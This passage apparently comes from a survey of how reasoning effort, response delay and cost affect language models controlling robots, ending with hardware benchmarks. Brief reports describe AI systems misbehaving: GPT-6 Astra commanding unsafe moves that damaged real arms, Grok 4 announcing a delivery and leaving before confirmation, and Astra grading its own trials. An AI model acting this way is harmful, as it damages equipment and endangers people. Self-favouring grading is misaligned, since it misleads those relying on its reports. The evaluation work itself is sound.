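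Astra's gain has been harder to reproduce. Wu and colleagues ran it on 20 RoboLab tasks, three times each at every effort level. It succeeded in 35 of 60 episodes (58 percent) at medium effort, 31 (52 percent) at high and 39 (65 percent) at extra-high. They conclude that higher effort generally helps but that more reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better actions. There are too few episodes to support either conclusion, since even the largest gap, between high and extra-high, has a p-value of about 0.14.

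*Embodied-Harness* (2026) reported no consistent improvement when Astra went from low to high effort on RoboSPA-Long, a benchmark of long tasks, and concluded that the choice of model matters more than the effort level. *Show-Harness* (2026) tested several models on five tasks involving a plate and found that more thinking mostly removed redundant steps without adding many successes.

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Astra watched a video of an assembly task and then had to fit a ring to a post and a sleeve to a cylinder. It succeeded in all five trials at each of low, medium and high effort. Because it already succeeded every time at low effort, these results can't show whether more effort helps. Five successes in five trials are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 percent.

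Opus 5.5 therefore has large gains in two quite different systems, while Astra has one clear gain, on LIBERO-10, and several results that are flat or too small to interpret. Extra effort probably helps Astra on some tasks, but there is little reason to expect a 16-point gain elsewhere.

### Why thinking might help

The best-supported explanation is that thinking improves the model's estimates of where things are. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking Astra for the position of the object it had to handle and comparing its answer with the true position.

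| Astra's effort | Average error | Median error | Estimates within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 14.1 cm | 11.2 cm | 7% |
| High | 10.7 cm | 9.2 cm | 10% |
| Extra-high | 9.1 cm | 7.0 cm | 28% |

Higher reasoning effort clearly went with better position estimates here. It is less clear whether they led to more successes, because Astra estimated positions better at high effort than at medium but succeeded slightly less often, though that drop may be due to chance. The two measurements also aren't fully comparable, because the position estimates seem to have come from larger images than the success rates did.

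The results with different picture sizes give some indirect support. At extra-high effort, larger pictures cut Astra's average error from 14.1 to 9.1 centimetres, almost exactly the same reduction as going from medium to extra-high effort. Its success rate also rose from 65 to 83 percent, a statistically significant increase. Larger pictures help in other ways too, such as making it easier to see whether the gripper is holding something, but a model that misjudges a can's position by 14 centimetres would very likely benefit from a more accurate estimate.

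Looking again from nearby seems to be at least as useful as thinking longer. When Wu and colleagues added a condition in which Astra moved closer, the average error fell further, to 7.2 centimetres, and 48 percent of the estimates were within 5 centimetres. This may partly explain why the effect of reasoning effort varies so much between harnesses, since a model that has many chances to approach, look and correct doesn't need a very good first estimate.

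Another possibility is that thinking helps with planning, such as deciding to turn on the stove before picking up the pot, but the evidence for this is weak. When Wu and colleagues tried a separate planning call, Astra's success rate fell from 65 to 62 percent, a difference of only two episodes. Planning may still help, since Astra was already at extra-high effort and could plan without being told to, but the result suggests that a lack of plans wasn't what held it back.

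*Show-Harness* supports the same conclusion. Its chess task, in which the robot had to place a piece called a cannon, separated planning errors from errors in locating and handling the piece. Most errors were in grasping and placing. Marking the target with a box in the picture also improved performance, as one would expect if models chose the right action but located the target imprecisely.

Planning could still explain the shorter episodes. A model that plans ahead might reach the same success or failure by a more direct route, which would leave the success rate unchanged.

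The third explanation is that a model checks its work better when it reasons longer. It might detect that the gripper closed on nothing and try again instead of moving the empty gripper to the basket. This seems quite plausible, since Du and colleagues found that Astra sometimes kept lifting or carrying with an empty gripper. But none of these experiments measured whether this happens less often at higher effort. The LIBERO-10 prompt's advice to check each grasp may also give low-effort models much of the same benefit.

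This would be fairly easy to test with recordings of the LIBERO-10 episodes. The simulator tracks whether the gripper is empty, so a researcher could count how many moves each model makes at each effort level before it responds to an empty gripper. The researcher could also measure how far the first grasp was from the object. Better first grasps at high effort would suggest that the extra reasoning helps with geometry, while equally bad first grasps followed by faster recovery would suggest that it helps with checking.

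### Why thinking might do harm

Berman and colleagues suggest that newer models may have overengineered their programs for the pendulum and the hopper. These are simple problems, and a model with a large budget might write an elaborate controller where a few lines would do. This is plausible but still a guess, because they didn't report whether the programs got longer or more complicated with more reasoning. The hopper was also their noisiest task. One could test the explanation directly by limiting program length at both settings and checking whether the gap disappeared.

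Their explanation for the legged robots is less convincing. They think extra reasoning may offset the benefits of planning by getting in the way of "nimble, reactive action". But in the published comparison for these robots, the models wrote programs, and a running program reacts at the same speed however long the model spent writing it. The simulator was also paused while the model thought. Extra reasoning therefore could not have slowed the robots' reactions, though it could have led to a worse program or a worse revision after a failed attempt.

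Slow correction is a more serious concern when the model chooses each command and the environment keeps changing while the model reasons. Neither main study tested this situation. In LIBERO-10, for example, the arm stays where it is until the next command.

When a model supervises a trained policy, extra thinking could also lead it to override proposals that would have worked. Mythos Preview overrode its VLA too often on familiar tasks, but that finding comes from comparing models, and Berman and colleagues didn't report how often each model followed the VLA at different reasoning settings. If this explanation is right, models should follow the VLA less often as the budget rises, and most of the lost episodes should contain an override.

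The results from Fang and colleagues show that this isn't inevitable, since Opus 5.5 did far better at high effort while working with a trained policy. Their system gave it clear rules for when to hand over control, which may have reduced second-guessing, whereas in Embody the model had to make that judgment at every step.

### Why the two main studies differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the models. All of Embody's models are older than the ones that gained on LIBERO-10. Mythos Preview, the strongest model in Embody's navigation tests, also gained the most from reasoning there. A single model generation can make a large difference. At low effort, Opus 5 succeeded in 10 percent of episodes and Opus 5.5 in 9 percent. At high effort, Opus 5 succeeded in 6 percent and Opus 5.5 in 33 percent.

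Comparing these two models only at low effort would have shown no progress. Berman and colleagues attribute the improvement between generations to skills such as better vision and 3D understanding, not to extra reasoning. Opus 5.5 complicates that conclusion because the two seem to go together: its advantage over Opus 5 appeared only when it thought more. One possible reason is that thinking about a picture helps only if the model can extract accurate information from it. Another is that Anthropic changed how much thinking each effort level produces.

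The control interfaces differ as well. In LIBERO-10, the model outputs a target position in metres, so a better estimate of the can's position produces a better command. A program that balances a robot doesn't depend on such estimates, and in the navigation tests the main difficulty was keeping track of the robot's position over time. If thinking mainly improves geometric reasoning, it should help more in LIBERO-10 than in most of Embody.

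Embody's direct-control tests on the arm are the closest match, because they used the same type of arm and tasks from the same family. But success in those tests was too rare to show much of a gain, so the two studies may not conflict here.

The range of budgets is probably not the main reason the Embody and LIBERO-10 results differ. Embody compared a high budget with little or no reasoning, while LIBERO-10 started at low effort, which already includes some thinking. If any amount of thinking helped, Embody's wider range should have produced the larger effect. The range could still matter if thinking helps only above some threshold, or if too much of it hurts performance. Embody's odd results for adaptive thinking at low effort suggest that the settings differ in more than the amount of thinking.

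A crossed experiment, which tests every combination of the possible causes, could separate them. It might use Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, Embody's arm commands and LIBERO-10's "move to" command, and low and high effort. That makes eight combinations, all run from the same starting arrangements with the same pictures, advice and limits. The possible results would mean different things:

- If Opus 5.5 gains from thinking with both kinds of command and Opus 4.6 with neither, the difference comes from the models.
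- If both models gain only with "move to", it comes from the interface.
- If only Opus 5.5 with "move to" gains, a new model and a suitable interface are both necessary.

Adding runs with thinking turned off, for models that allow it, would test the range of budgets too.

The experiment would have to be larger than either original study's tests of a single model, because it compares two gains and the uncertainty in both adds up. Detecting a 16-point difference between the gains four times out of five would take about 270 episodes per combination, or roughly 2,200 in total, if the starting arrangements were not matched. Matching them should reduce that number considerably.

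The choice of tasks would matter as much as the number of episodes. If Opus 4.6 fails almost every episode at both effort levels, it will again be unclear whether the model doesn't benefit from thinking or the tasks are too hard for it. The basket tasks would be a good place to start, perhaps with larger pictures or the distance-reading cursor for every model, so that even the older model sometimes succeeds at low effort.

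## Counting the time and money that thinking costs

Higher reasoning effort made some models more successful at LIBERO-10, but success rates don't measure how long a model took or how much its calls cost. The delay from thinking couldn't affect those results, because Espinola and colleagues advance the simulation only while the arm is moving, so objects stay in place while the model thinks.

### What a paused simulator leaves out

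A simulator that pauses while a model thinks measures how good the model's decisions would be if it could make them instantly. This is useful because inference may get much faster, and a model that can't balance a robot with unlimited time won't balance it under a time limit. But as *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* points out, the resulting success rates don't measure whether the model decides in time.

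The gap is widest for legged robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling one in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Models without reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is at least 200 times too slow. A toppling robot hits the floor in about a second, but at that speed a model needs 7 to 14 minutes to produce the commands for two seconds of balancing.

Reasoning makes models slower to respond. Berman and colleagues didn't run a formal latency study, but their logs give rough response times. Without reasoning, most turns took 2 to 8 seconds with text alone and 5 to 15 seconds with one or two images. At high reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes up to three minutes. Extra-high reasoning took about twice as long as high. They didn't pause the simulator for the robot arm, which can hold still between commands.

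Some newer systems are slower still. In Huang and colleagues' tests of the Agent2Act harness, GPT-6 Astra at high effort averaged 32.5 minutes on tasks that mostly involved picking out one object. It made about 17 decisions per task, so each took nearly two minutes, including any depth queries and the movement. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) limits its simulated episodes to 150 calls and five hours, which also works out to two minutes a call.

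### A still can and a moving can

Suppose a model needs 50 calls to put a can in a basket, and each move lasts about half a second, as on LIBERO-10. The arm moves for only about 28 seconds in total, but the episode takes just under 9 minutes at 10 seconds a call and almost 34 minutes at 40 seconds a call. If the can stands still, the delay doesn't change the model's observations, so the success rate should be the same as in a paused simulator, though the user waits longer.

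Suppose the can is on a conveyor belt that moves one centimetre a second. If the simulator pauses during each model call, the can moves only while the arm does, about half a centimetre per turn, and a gripper that opens to 8 centimetres can usually still grasp it. If the simulator keeps running, the can travels 10 centimetres during a 10-second call and 40 centimetres during a 40-second one, and the gripper misses it in both cases.

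The model could aim ahead of the can, but it would have to estimate how long its reply would take. On this belt, each second of error in that estimate moves the grasp another centimetre off target, and the typical high-reasoning turns in Embody ranged from 15 to 60 seconds. More thinking might therefore help the model locate the can more exactly in the image but make it harder to predict how far the can will have moved by the time of the grasp.

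Delay determines whether a robot succeeds when it has to balance, catch something or work around moving people. It doesn't affect the success rate when nothing important happens between commands, as in sorting groceries, walking through an empty building, or writing a controller before the robot starts.

Some tasks that look static keep changing while the model thinks. A tilted bottle, for example, keeps pouring. The wine-pouring task in RoboWorld accepts 135 to 165 millilitres, and a bottle pouring 10 millilitres a second passes through that range in three seconds. A model that tilted the bottle with one command and righted it with the next would overfill the glass unless the simulator paused while the model was thinking.

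RoboDojo pauses while the model thinks, so only arm movements count toward the step limit. Zhang and colleagues still saw Astra miss an object on a conveyor there, so slow replies were evidently not its only problem with moving objects.

### When the clock keeps running

Few robot studies have run the same tasks both with the simulator paused while the model thinks and with it running. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a case in which the rate of safe success fell from 19.8 percent to 0.7 percent, and longer delays were associated with more collisions. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests an agent among pedestrians and vehicles under both conditions. In one running episode, the feedback to the model read "While you were deciding, you collided with a pedestrian." The prompt for the running version also recommends shorter actions, so comparing the two versions measures the combined effect of the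 clock and the advice.

Computer games provide better-controlled evidence. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six types of game, played from text descriptions. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply, while Jev, a model built to choose quickly from a list of options, took about half a second. With the games paused, Sol did better than Jev in five of the six. With the games running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Jev lost points under the running clock in every game except one, which let it schedule its actions in advance.

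Extra reasoning can also stop helping when the clock runs. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at low and high reasoning effort on 50 game and web tasks. With the clock paused, high effort helped all six, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time if each model were equally likely to gain or lose. With the clock running, the effects were mixed. Moving from low to high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42 to 58 percent with the clock paused, but lowered it from 16 to 8 percent with the clock running. That drop is only four tasks, so it could be luck. Running the clock had a much clearer effect, cutting Claude Opus 5's success rate at high effort from 70 to 14 percent.

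These games demand faster reactions than most tabletop tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how much performance a robot arm would lose while its model thinks. But they show that pausing a test while models think can rank two models wrongly for a world that keeps moving, and that the best level of reasoning effort may also differ.

### The price of a success

Money matters even when the objects in a task don't move. Espinola and colleagues published the cost of each set of 100 LIBERO-10 episodes. Dividing that by the number of successes gives the cost per success, which includes the money spent on failures.

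| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Cost of each extra success, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $16.60 | $14.00 | $16.10 | $15.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $6.00 | $7.80 | $18.20 | $64.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $4.30 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $6.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.50 | $8.70 | $5.50 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $20.70 | $25.80 | $94.50 | No extra successes |

The table omits GPT-6 Luna because it never succeeded in its 300 episodes, so its cost per success is undefined. The episodes cost only $47 in total.

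Raising Opus 5.5 from low to high effort cut its cost per success from about $10.40 to $5.50. Its total cost rose from $94 to $180, but its successes rose from 9 to 33. The low-effort cost per success is a rough estimate because it rests on only nine successes. The 95% interval for that success rate gives a range of about $6 to $20.

Argon shows the opposite pattern. At high effort, it would have needed 130 successes in 100 episodes to match its low-effort cost per success, so even a perfect score would not have been enough. However, limits and errors cut off many of its episodes at every effort level, and a harness with looser limits might give different figures.

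Between low and high effort, Astra's success rate and total cost both rose by a little over half, so its cost per success barely changed. It made about the same number of calls, but each one cost more on average. Argon's extra cost also came from more expensive calls, with the average cost per call rising from 3.7 to 14.6 cents.

Cost per success treats a failure as costing nothing beyond the model's bill. With a real robot, someone may have to pick up the can or mop up the soup. If c is the cost of an episode, p the success rate and f the cost of clearing up after a failure, then:

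cost per success = [c + (1 − p) × f] ÷ p

If each failure costs $5 (f = $5), Astra costs $29.50 per success at low effort and $22.50 at high effort, so high effort becomes clearly better. Argon is still cheaper at low effort, costing $15.70 per success compared with $24.90 at high effort. High effort is worth the money for Argon only if each failure costs about $20 or more.

If failures do little harm, several attempts by a less expensive model may be better value than one attempt by the best. Three attempts by Sol at high effort cost at most about $4.90, compared with $7.10 for one by Astra. Going by Sol's success rate on each task, at least one of its three attempts would succeed about 49 percent of the time, against 44 percent for Astra's single attempt. The estimate for Sol is probably slightly too high, because Sol may fail every time from some starting arrangements. Retrying also requires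 a way to recognise success and to reset the scene after a failure.

An average over ten tasks can also hide which tasks benefit from more thinking. On the two moka pot tasks, Sol spent $22.70 at low effort and never succeeded. At high effort, it spent $38.10 and succeeded eight times, or $4.80 per success. When putting a book in a caddy, it succeeded twice at each level, but high effort cost twice as much. Ideally, the model would think harder about the moka pots than about the book.

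### Deciding when to think

A robot could save time and money by calling on a language model only when it needs to. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Robot Think?*, trained a small network, RARRL, to make that choice. It doesn't move the robot itself. At each step it sees the instruction, whether the last action worked, a short history and how much of the computing budget is left. It then chooses one of three options:

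- Act at once, without calling the language model.
- Ask the model for a plan of up to 256 tokens.
- Ask for a plan and then a check of it, with up to 512 tokens for each.

The network learned by trial and error in a simplified simulation of household tasks. It earned a point for completing a delivery and lost points for failed actions and for time. The simulation assumed that thinking makes the next action less likely to fail, especially when the situation is uncertain, for example after recent failures. The network therefore couldn't learn that thinking sometimes leads a language model to reject a good action.

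Liu and colleagues then tested it on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the language model.

| ALFRED tasks | Method | Success | Time per episode | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Think at every step | 84.0% | 42.3 s | 4,100 |
| Navigation | Hand-written rule | 72.4% | 27.6 s | 1,700 |
| Navigation | RARRL | 82.7% | 25.1 s | 980 |
| Delivery | Think at every step | 71.2% | 55.1 s | 4,500 |
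| Delivery | Hand-written rule | 60.5% | 36.9 s | 2,100 |
| Delivery | RARRL | 69.5% | 33.7 s | 1,350 |

RARRL took about 40 percent less time than thinking at every step and used at least 70 percent fewer tokens, while its success rate was less than 2 percentage points lower. The savings are convincing, but the success rates are less precise than reported. Liu and colleagues give errors of about 2 percentage points from 50 episodes per category, but 50 pass-or-fail episodes would normally give an error of 5 or 6.

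In the simplified tasks, when the network could not see the remaining budget, it called the model 15.8 times per episode instead of 11.3, and its success rate fell from 87.6 to 80.9 percent. When Liu and colleagues suddenly cut the budget partway through an episode, the full network reduced its calls to 7.6 and still succeeded 74.9 percent of the time. The hand-written rule kept calling the model as often as before, and its success rate fell to 61.8 percent.

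GPT-4o mini is an old model that doesn't reason before it answers, and each call took only 0.8 seconds. Skipping a 40-second call would save far more time, but nobody knows whether the same network could tell when a modern reasoning model needs help. RARRL's three options differ in the number of calls and the length of the answers, not in effort level, so the experiment doesn't show whether RARRL could choose well between low, medium and high effort.

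Models with adaptive thinking choose how much to think, but they don't reliably take the clock into account. Tang and colleagues describe a board game in which Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had 10 seconds to move, then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes training models with a clock that runs slowly at first and then faster, so that they learn the consequences of thinking for longer.

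### Leaving fast motion to a trained policy

Another way to save time is to let a trained policy move the robot and have the language model advise it occasionally. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LIBERO tasks after adding a hidden error to every motion command, which kept pulling the arm off course. The policy couldn't identify the cause of its failures. Opus 5.5 compared the commanded and actual movements and sent back corrections such as "push right, slightly".

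| Controller | Success with a constant error | Median time to a success | Input tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 9% | 11 s | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 78% | 2.1 min | 1.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 53% | 2.3 min | 759,000 |
| Policy advised by Opus 5.5 | 87% | 55 s | 8,000 |

Opus cost 52 cents per episode when it controlled the arm itself and 13 cents when it advised a policy. It gave advice after each of the policy's first three short bursts of movement and then after every fourth burst. The robot stood still during each call, which took about 8 seconds, so most of the 55 seconds was spent waiting.

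This division of labour suits the problem unusually well. A constant error is still there when the advice arrives, whereas a rolling can would have moved by then. The policy had also trained on these tasks and succeeded 96 percent of the time without the added error, so it only had to correct for the error, not learn a new skill. It did need training to use the advice. When the researchers put the same corrections in the prompt of a version without that training, success with a random error fell from 42 to 16 percent. When there was no added error, false alarms from Opus lowered the trained system's success rate to 89 percent.

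*TypeGo* (2026) has the language model plan the next steps while the robot carries out the current ones, so the robot keeps moving during much of the planning delay. This works as long as the current movement ends roughly as the model expected.

The slow thinking can also happen before the episode starts. Between games, Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures, test corrections in paused copies of the game and write instructions for later games. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with no calls to Sol during play.

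### Reporting time and money

The most useful way to report speed is a curve showing the share of all episodes solved within each amount of elapsed time. In the RoboThink tests, the advised policy had solved 53 percent of episodes after one minute and Astra 1 percent, but after five minutes they had solved 86 and 81 percent. The choice between them therefore matters much more under a one-minute deadline than a five-minute one, which a single success rate wouldn't show. Median time to success is less informative than the curve because it ignores failures and can make a model look fast when it solves only the easy tasks.

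A second curve should show the share of episodes solved at each level of spending. Testers should also publish the token counts behind it, since prices change and the LIBERO-10 costs are estimates based on token use, prices and how much of the prompt the provider had cached. Separate curves for each effort level would show how much must be spent before more thinking starts to solve more episodes for the same money.

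Both curves should come from paused and unpaused runs with the same starting states, so that the difference between the runs shows how much delay affects performance. Embodied First Exam offers both settings. If nothing in the task moves by itself, a few unpaused episodes should be enough to confirm that the results match the paused ones.

Unpaused results are harder to reproduce because, as *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) notes, they depend on the hardware and on how busy the provider is. Testers can instead advance the simulation by a fixed amount for every token the model generates. Tang and colleagues used 64 tokens per simulated second, so a reply of 1,280 tokens advanced the simulation by 20 seconds. This method is repeatable, but it ignores differences in speed between models. Testers could also run the simulation at a half, a tenth and a hundredth of normal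 speed, which would show how much faster a model must become to do the task.

An unpaused test also has to specify whether the robot holds its pose, continues its last movement or retreats to somewhere safe while it waits. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* finds that researchers rarely specify this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends reporting how often the model missed a deadline and how old its observations were, because an average response time can hide both. In one game of Snake that Pan and colleagues recorded, turning left was safe when the model saw the board. But the reply took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the snake went one square further down before turning left, and died.

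## Repeating the test on physical robots

On a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back after every trial, and parts heat up and drift out of calibration. A bad command that would only fail the episode in a simulator can also break something. GPT-6 Astra topped RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard in September 2026. But *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zhang and colleagues tried the model on real arms, they stopped after 33 recorded trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

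### Running a fair trial on hardware

Real sensors and motors are imprecise in ways that simulators often leave out. An arm sags under its own weight, for example, so the gripper ends up slightly away from where the model sent it. In one task that Leet and colleagues tested, the robot had to stack bowls that were too wide for its gripper, so the models had to pinch a bowl's thin side wall. A successful pinch gave almost the same finger reading as closing on nothing. The only reliable check was to lift the gripper and look, which the stronger models did consistently. Weaker models often misread the number and wasted moves regrasping a bowl they already held.

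Long thinking can also strain a physical arm. Gemini 4 Argon replied so slowly that it sometimes left an arm stretched out against gravity until the arm overheated, which ended the trial. Waiting is therefore safe only if the arm stops in a position that takes little force to hold.

Robots wear with use, so if a tester runs one model in July and another in October, a loose joint could look like a difference between the models. The best protection is to alternate models within the same session. *RoboColosseum*, a network of robots at 124 sites, runs two systems one after the other on the same robot and task.

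Testers who reset a scene by hand never put the objects back in exactly the same place, but they can limit the variation. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) began each task with a fixed starting position, constant lighting, the same obstacles, a charged battery and a cleared model memory. Some benchmarks give operators reference photographs of the starting scene.

The person scoring a trial may favour a model they expect to do well. *RoboColosseum* therefore calls the two systems A and B and never tells the evaluator which is which. The evaluator could probably still guess easily which type of system was running, though not which company made it, because a language model pauses between moves and a trained policy mostly doesn't.

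Physical tests also need a rule for scoring safety stops. In RoboColosseum, an evaluator can end any attempt that might damage something, and the attempt counts as a failure. When one VLA behaved dangerously on its first attempt at a drawer task, the team cancelled the other 24 trials and scored them as zero too. This is reasonable in a ranking meant to penalise dangerous behaviour, but it counts one observed failure as 25. Reporting the numbers of completed trials and safety stops separately would be better.

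Software limits can prevent some accidents. Leet and colleagues limited how far an arm could travel in one move and adjusted commands that exceeded the robot's range. The limits also affect the score, because the model has to split a long movement into several moves. A log should therefore record each command the model gave, what the robot actually carried out, and every time a person touched the robot and why.

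### Robots on wheels, legs and rotors

Butter-Bench tested whether a model could use a TurtleBot 4 to run an errand, "pass the butter". The TurtleBot 4 is a small wheeled robot with cameras and a laser scanner but no arm. The models chose from tools such as "drive", "take photo" and "navigate to", so the robot's own software handled the movement. Each model attempted six tasks, five times each.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, completing 40 percent of its attempts, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 percent and GPT-5 with 30. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand, averaged 95 percent. Each model made only 30 attempts, so the 95% interval for Gemini runs from about 25 to 58 percent. That is precise enough to show that people did better, but not to rank the best models. All the models date from 2025, so these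 results don't show how current ones would do.

Many of the failures had little to do with movement. In one task, the person who wanted the butter had left the spot marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. No model did. In another, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 announced the delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later. Opus 4.1 completed 60 percent of its attempts at planning a long route, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot had drifted close enough to the kitchen during repeated failed attempts to finish the task.

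Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model helps people use a robot. Eight employees with no robotics expertise, in two teams, tried to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. In June 2026, a second *Project Fetch* study (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone at maximum effort. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the prompt and approved the commands.

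Opus took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials on the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. The speed-up is impressive, but it is mostly evidence about writing software for a robot, because the tasks were jobs such as connecting to the robot's camera and writing a program to detect the ball. When Opus had to fetch the ball autonomously, it got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push.

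Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* ran a similar test with a drone, which had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five simulated sub-tasks, called Drone-Bench, and had people work with coding agents to set a baseline for each. It then tested 15 models that wrote their own programs. In the best of ten runs, models matched the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks. On average, the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on only three.

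Fable then flew the real drone. It followed a person more closely than the baseline program did, but it also mistook a wall for a doorway and flew at it. In simulation, Fable had fallen short on one sub-task, building a map of the office from video, and errors in the map made it navigate poorly.

Berman and colleagues used several models to control a physical Go2, the four-legged robot from their simulated tests, while a pretrained gait handled the walking. One task was to find an overturned table marked with a blue X about 25 feet behind the robot. The most common failure was stopping more than a metre short, which had also happened in simulation. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward the table's reflection in a glass door, and someone had to stop the robot.

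No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone, whatever harness or extra help it had. Models walked past openings, or proceeded as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a crosshair drawn on its camera image and treated a small trash can to the left of the crosshair as out of the way. The can was directly ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Berman and colleagues don't give trial counts, so these runs show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

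### Nine models on the same arms

Leet and colleagues ran the most systematic hardware comparison of language models. They tested nine models on a pair of YAM robot arms with three cameras. Some models ran at several effort levels or service speeds, which made 15 configurations. Each configuration had 20 trials on each of six RoboDojo tasks, or 1,800 trials in all. The models gave target positions for the grippers and could make at most 40 moves per trial.

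The score gives partial credit. In the task of storing three objects in a safe, for example, each object placed inside earns 25 percent, and closing the lid earns the last 25 percent. Each trial is scored by the highest stage reached, even if the model later undoes the work.

Argon had the highest average score, 48.4 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort was 0.13 points behind. Astra scored 42.5 percent at high effort. These scores mostly reflect tasks that models left partly finished, though the five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70 percent of trials, compared with at most 25 percent for the four weaker models.

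The weaker models usually chose the right next step but used too many moves. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in about 60 percent of their grasps, compared with 32 to 39 percent for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 missed only a third of the time but needed an average of 6.7 moves to position the gripper. With more moves, all of these models would probably have finished more tasks.

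*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* supports this. That study also used physical YAM arms, but Astra could write programs and take tens of minutes over a task. Astra succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in seven of eight set-ups. The tasks were different, so the move limit may explain only part of the gap.

When a stronger model scored badly in the tests by Leet and colleagues, it had usually made a mistake it couldn't undo, such as squeezing a curved pen lid so that it shot out of reach. In one task, the robot had to stand up two bottles. The best configurations of the nine models stood up one bottle in 6 of 180 trials and never both. This result reflects the set-up as much as the models, because the bottles lay so far away that the robot's arms were almost fully stretched, and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt.

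Another weakness is that Astra graded every trial from video, including those in which it controlled the robot. In the work by Du and colleagues, it judged individual moves fairly strictly, but there it had access to the aim of each move. Leet and colleagues do not compare its grades with human ones. Having people grade even a hundred of the 1,800 recordings, without knowing which model was in control, would show whether Astra's grades favoured its own trials.

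Leet and colleagues also plotted scores against release dates. Among models that set a new record between July and October 2026, the score doubled about every 54 days, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 60 days. Newer models clearly did better, but this rate can't last, because one more doubling would take the best score to 97 percent and the scale ends at 100. The estimate depends on whether Argon's 0.13-point lead counts as a record, which it did in only 45 percent of their resampled datasets.

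The best speed also rose, from 12 completed stages an hour to 54, but Astra reached the higher figure on OpenAI's "ultrafast" service, at $4.51 per stage. On the ordinary service, Astra completed 31.5 stages an hour at $1.67 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much slower but cost 38 cents per stage.

### Blind comparisons across 124 sites

RoboColosseum replaces fixed tasks with more varied ones. Between September 17 and October 28, 2026, its operators compared five VLAs and three language models (Astra, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) in places such as homes, offices and food courts. In its "Open Track", an operator makes up a task using whatever objects are there. Two systems then attempt it, and the operator records whether each succeeded, how far it got, which did better and how hard the task seemed on a scale of 1 to 10.

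Counting wins would be unfair to a system that happened to get hard tasks, so the ranking estimates the systems' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, as Yang and colleagues did:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A system has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73 percent chance if its ability is one unit higher. If two systems both fail a task, it was probably hard, and if both succeed, it was probably easy, but a simple count of wins would treat both cases as ties. The team then converts the ratings to an Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

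Each of the 5,699 comparisons used a different task, so each task was attempted only twice. The method therefore starts from the operator's difficulty rating and adjusts it using the results. This is sensible, but it relies on operators judging difficulty consistently. If they rate a task after watching two robots fail at it, they may rate it harder than they would have beforehand.

Language models got further than VLAs in 394 of 901 comparisons, VLAs got further in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, Opus 5.5 made 12 points more progress than its VLA opponents and Astra made 11 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. But no system succeeded in more than 13 percent of its attempts in any category of task. Across all systems, the success rate was 31 percent on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4 percent on those rated 9 or 10.

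The interface may have limited the language models' performance. They had to give joint angles, had at most 30 calls per trial and had no tool for running code. In the Embo-Harness simulations, Astra's success rate fell by more than half when it had to produce joint angles without inverse kinematics.

A stable ranking required many comparisons. RoboColosseum ranked the systems on random subsets of its data and checked how many pairs kept the same order as in the full ranking. Agreement averaged 90 percent with about 1,100 comparisons and 95 percent with about 4,800. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so at 90 percent agreement about three pairs are ordered differently from the full ranking. The 95 percent figure overstates the ranking's stability, because a subset of 4,800 contains more than four fifths of the full data and is bound to agree with it.

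After some initial trials, the software favoured pairs of systems where one more comparison would reduce uncertainty most. This method reached about 90 percent agreement in 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs at random took about 1,000.

A tougher test is to split the sites into two halves and rank the systems separately in each. The table shows the results for the three robots in the Open Track. Its last column shows how closely the order of the five VLAs in that track matched their order in a second, "Fine-tune" track, in which each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

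| Robot | Top-rated system | Pairs in the same order in both halves | VLA pairs in the same order after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka (one arm) | GPT-6 Astra | about 85% | 3 of 10 |
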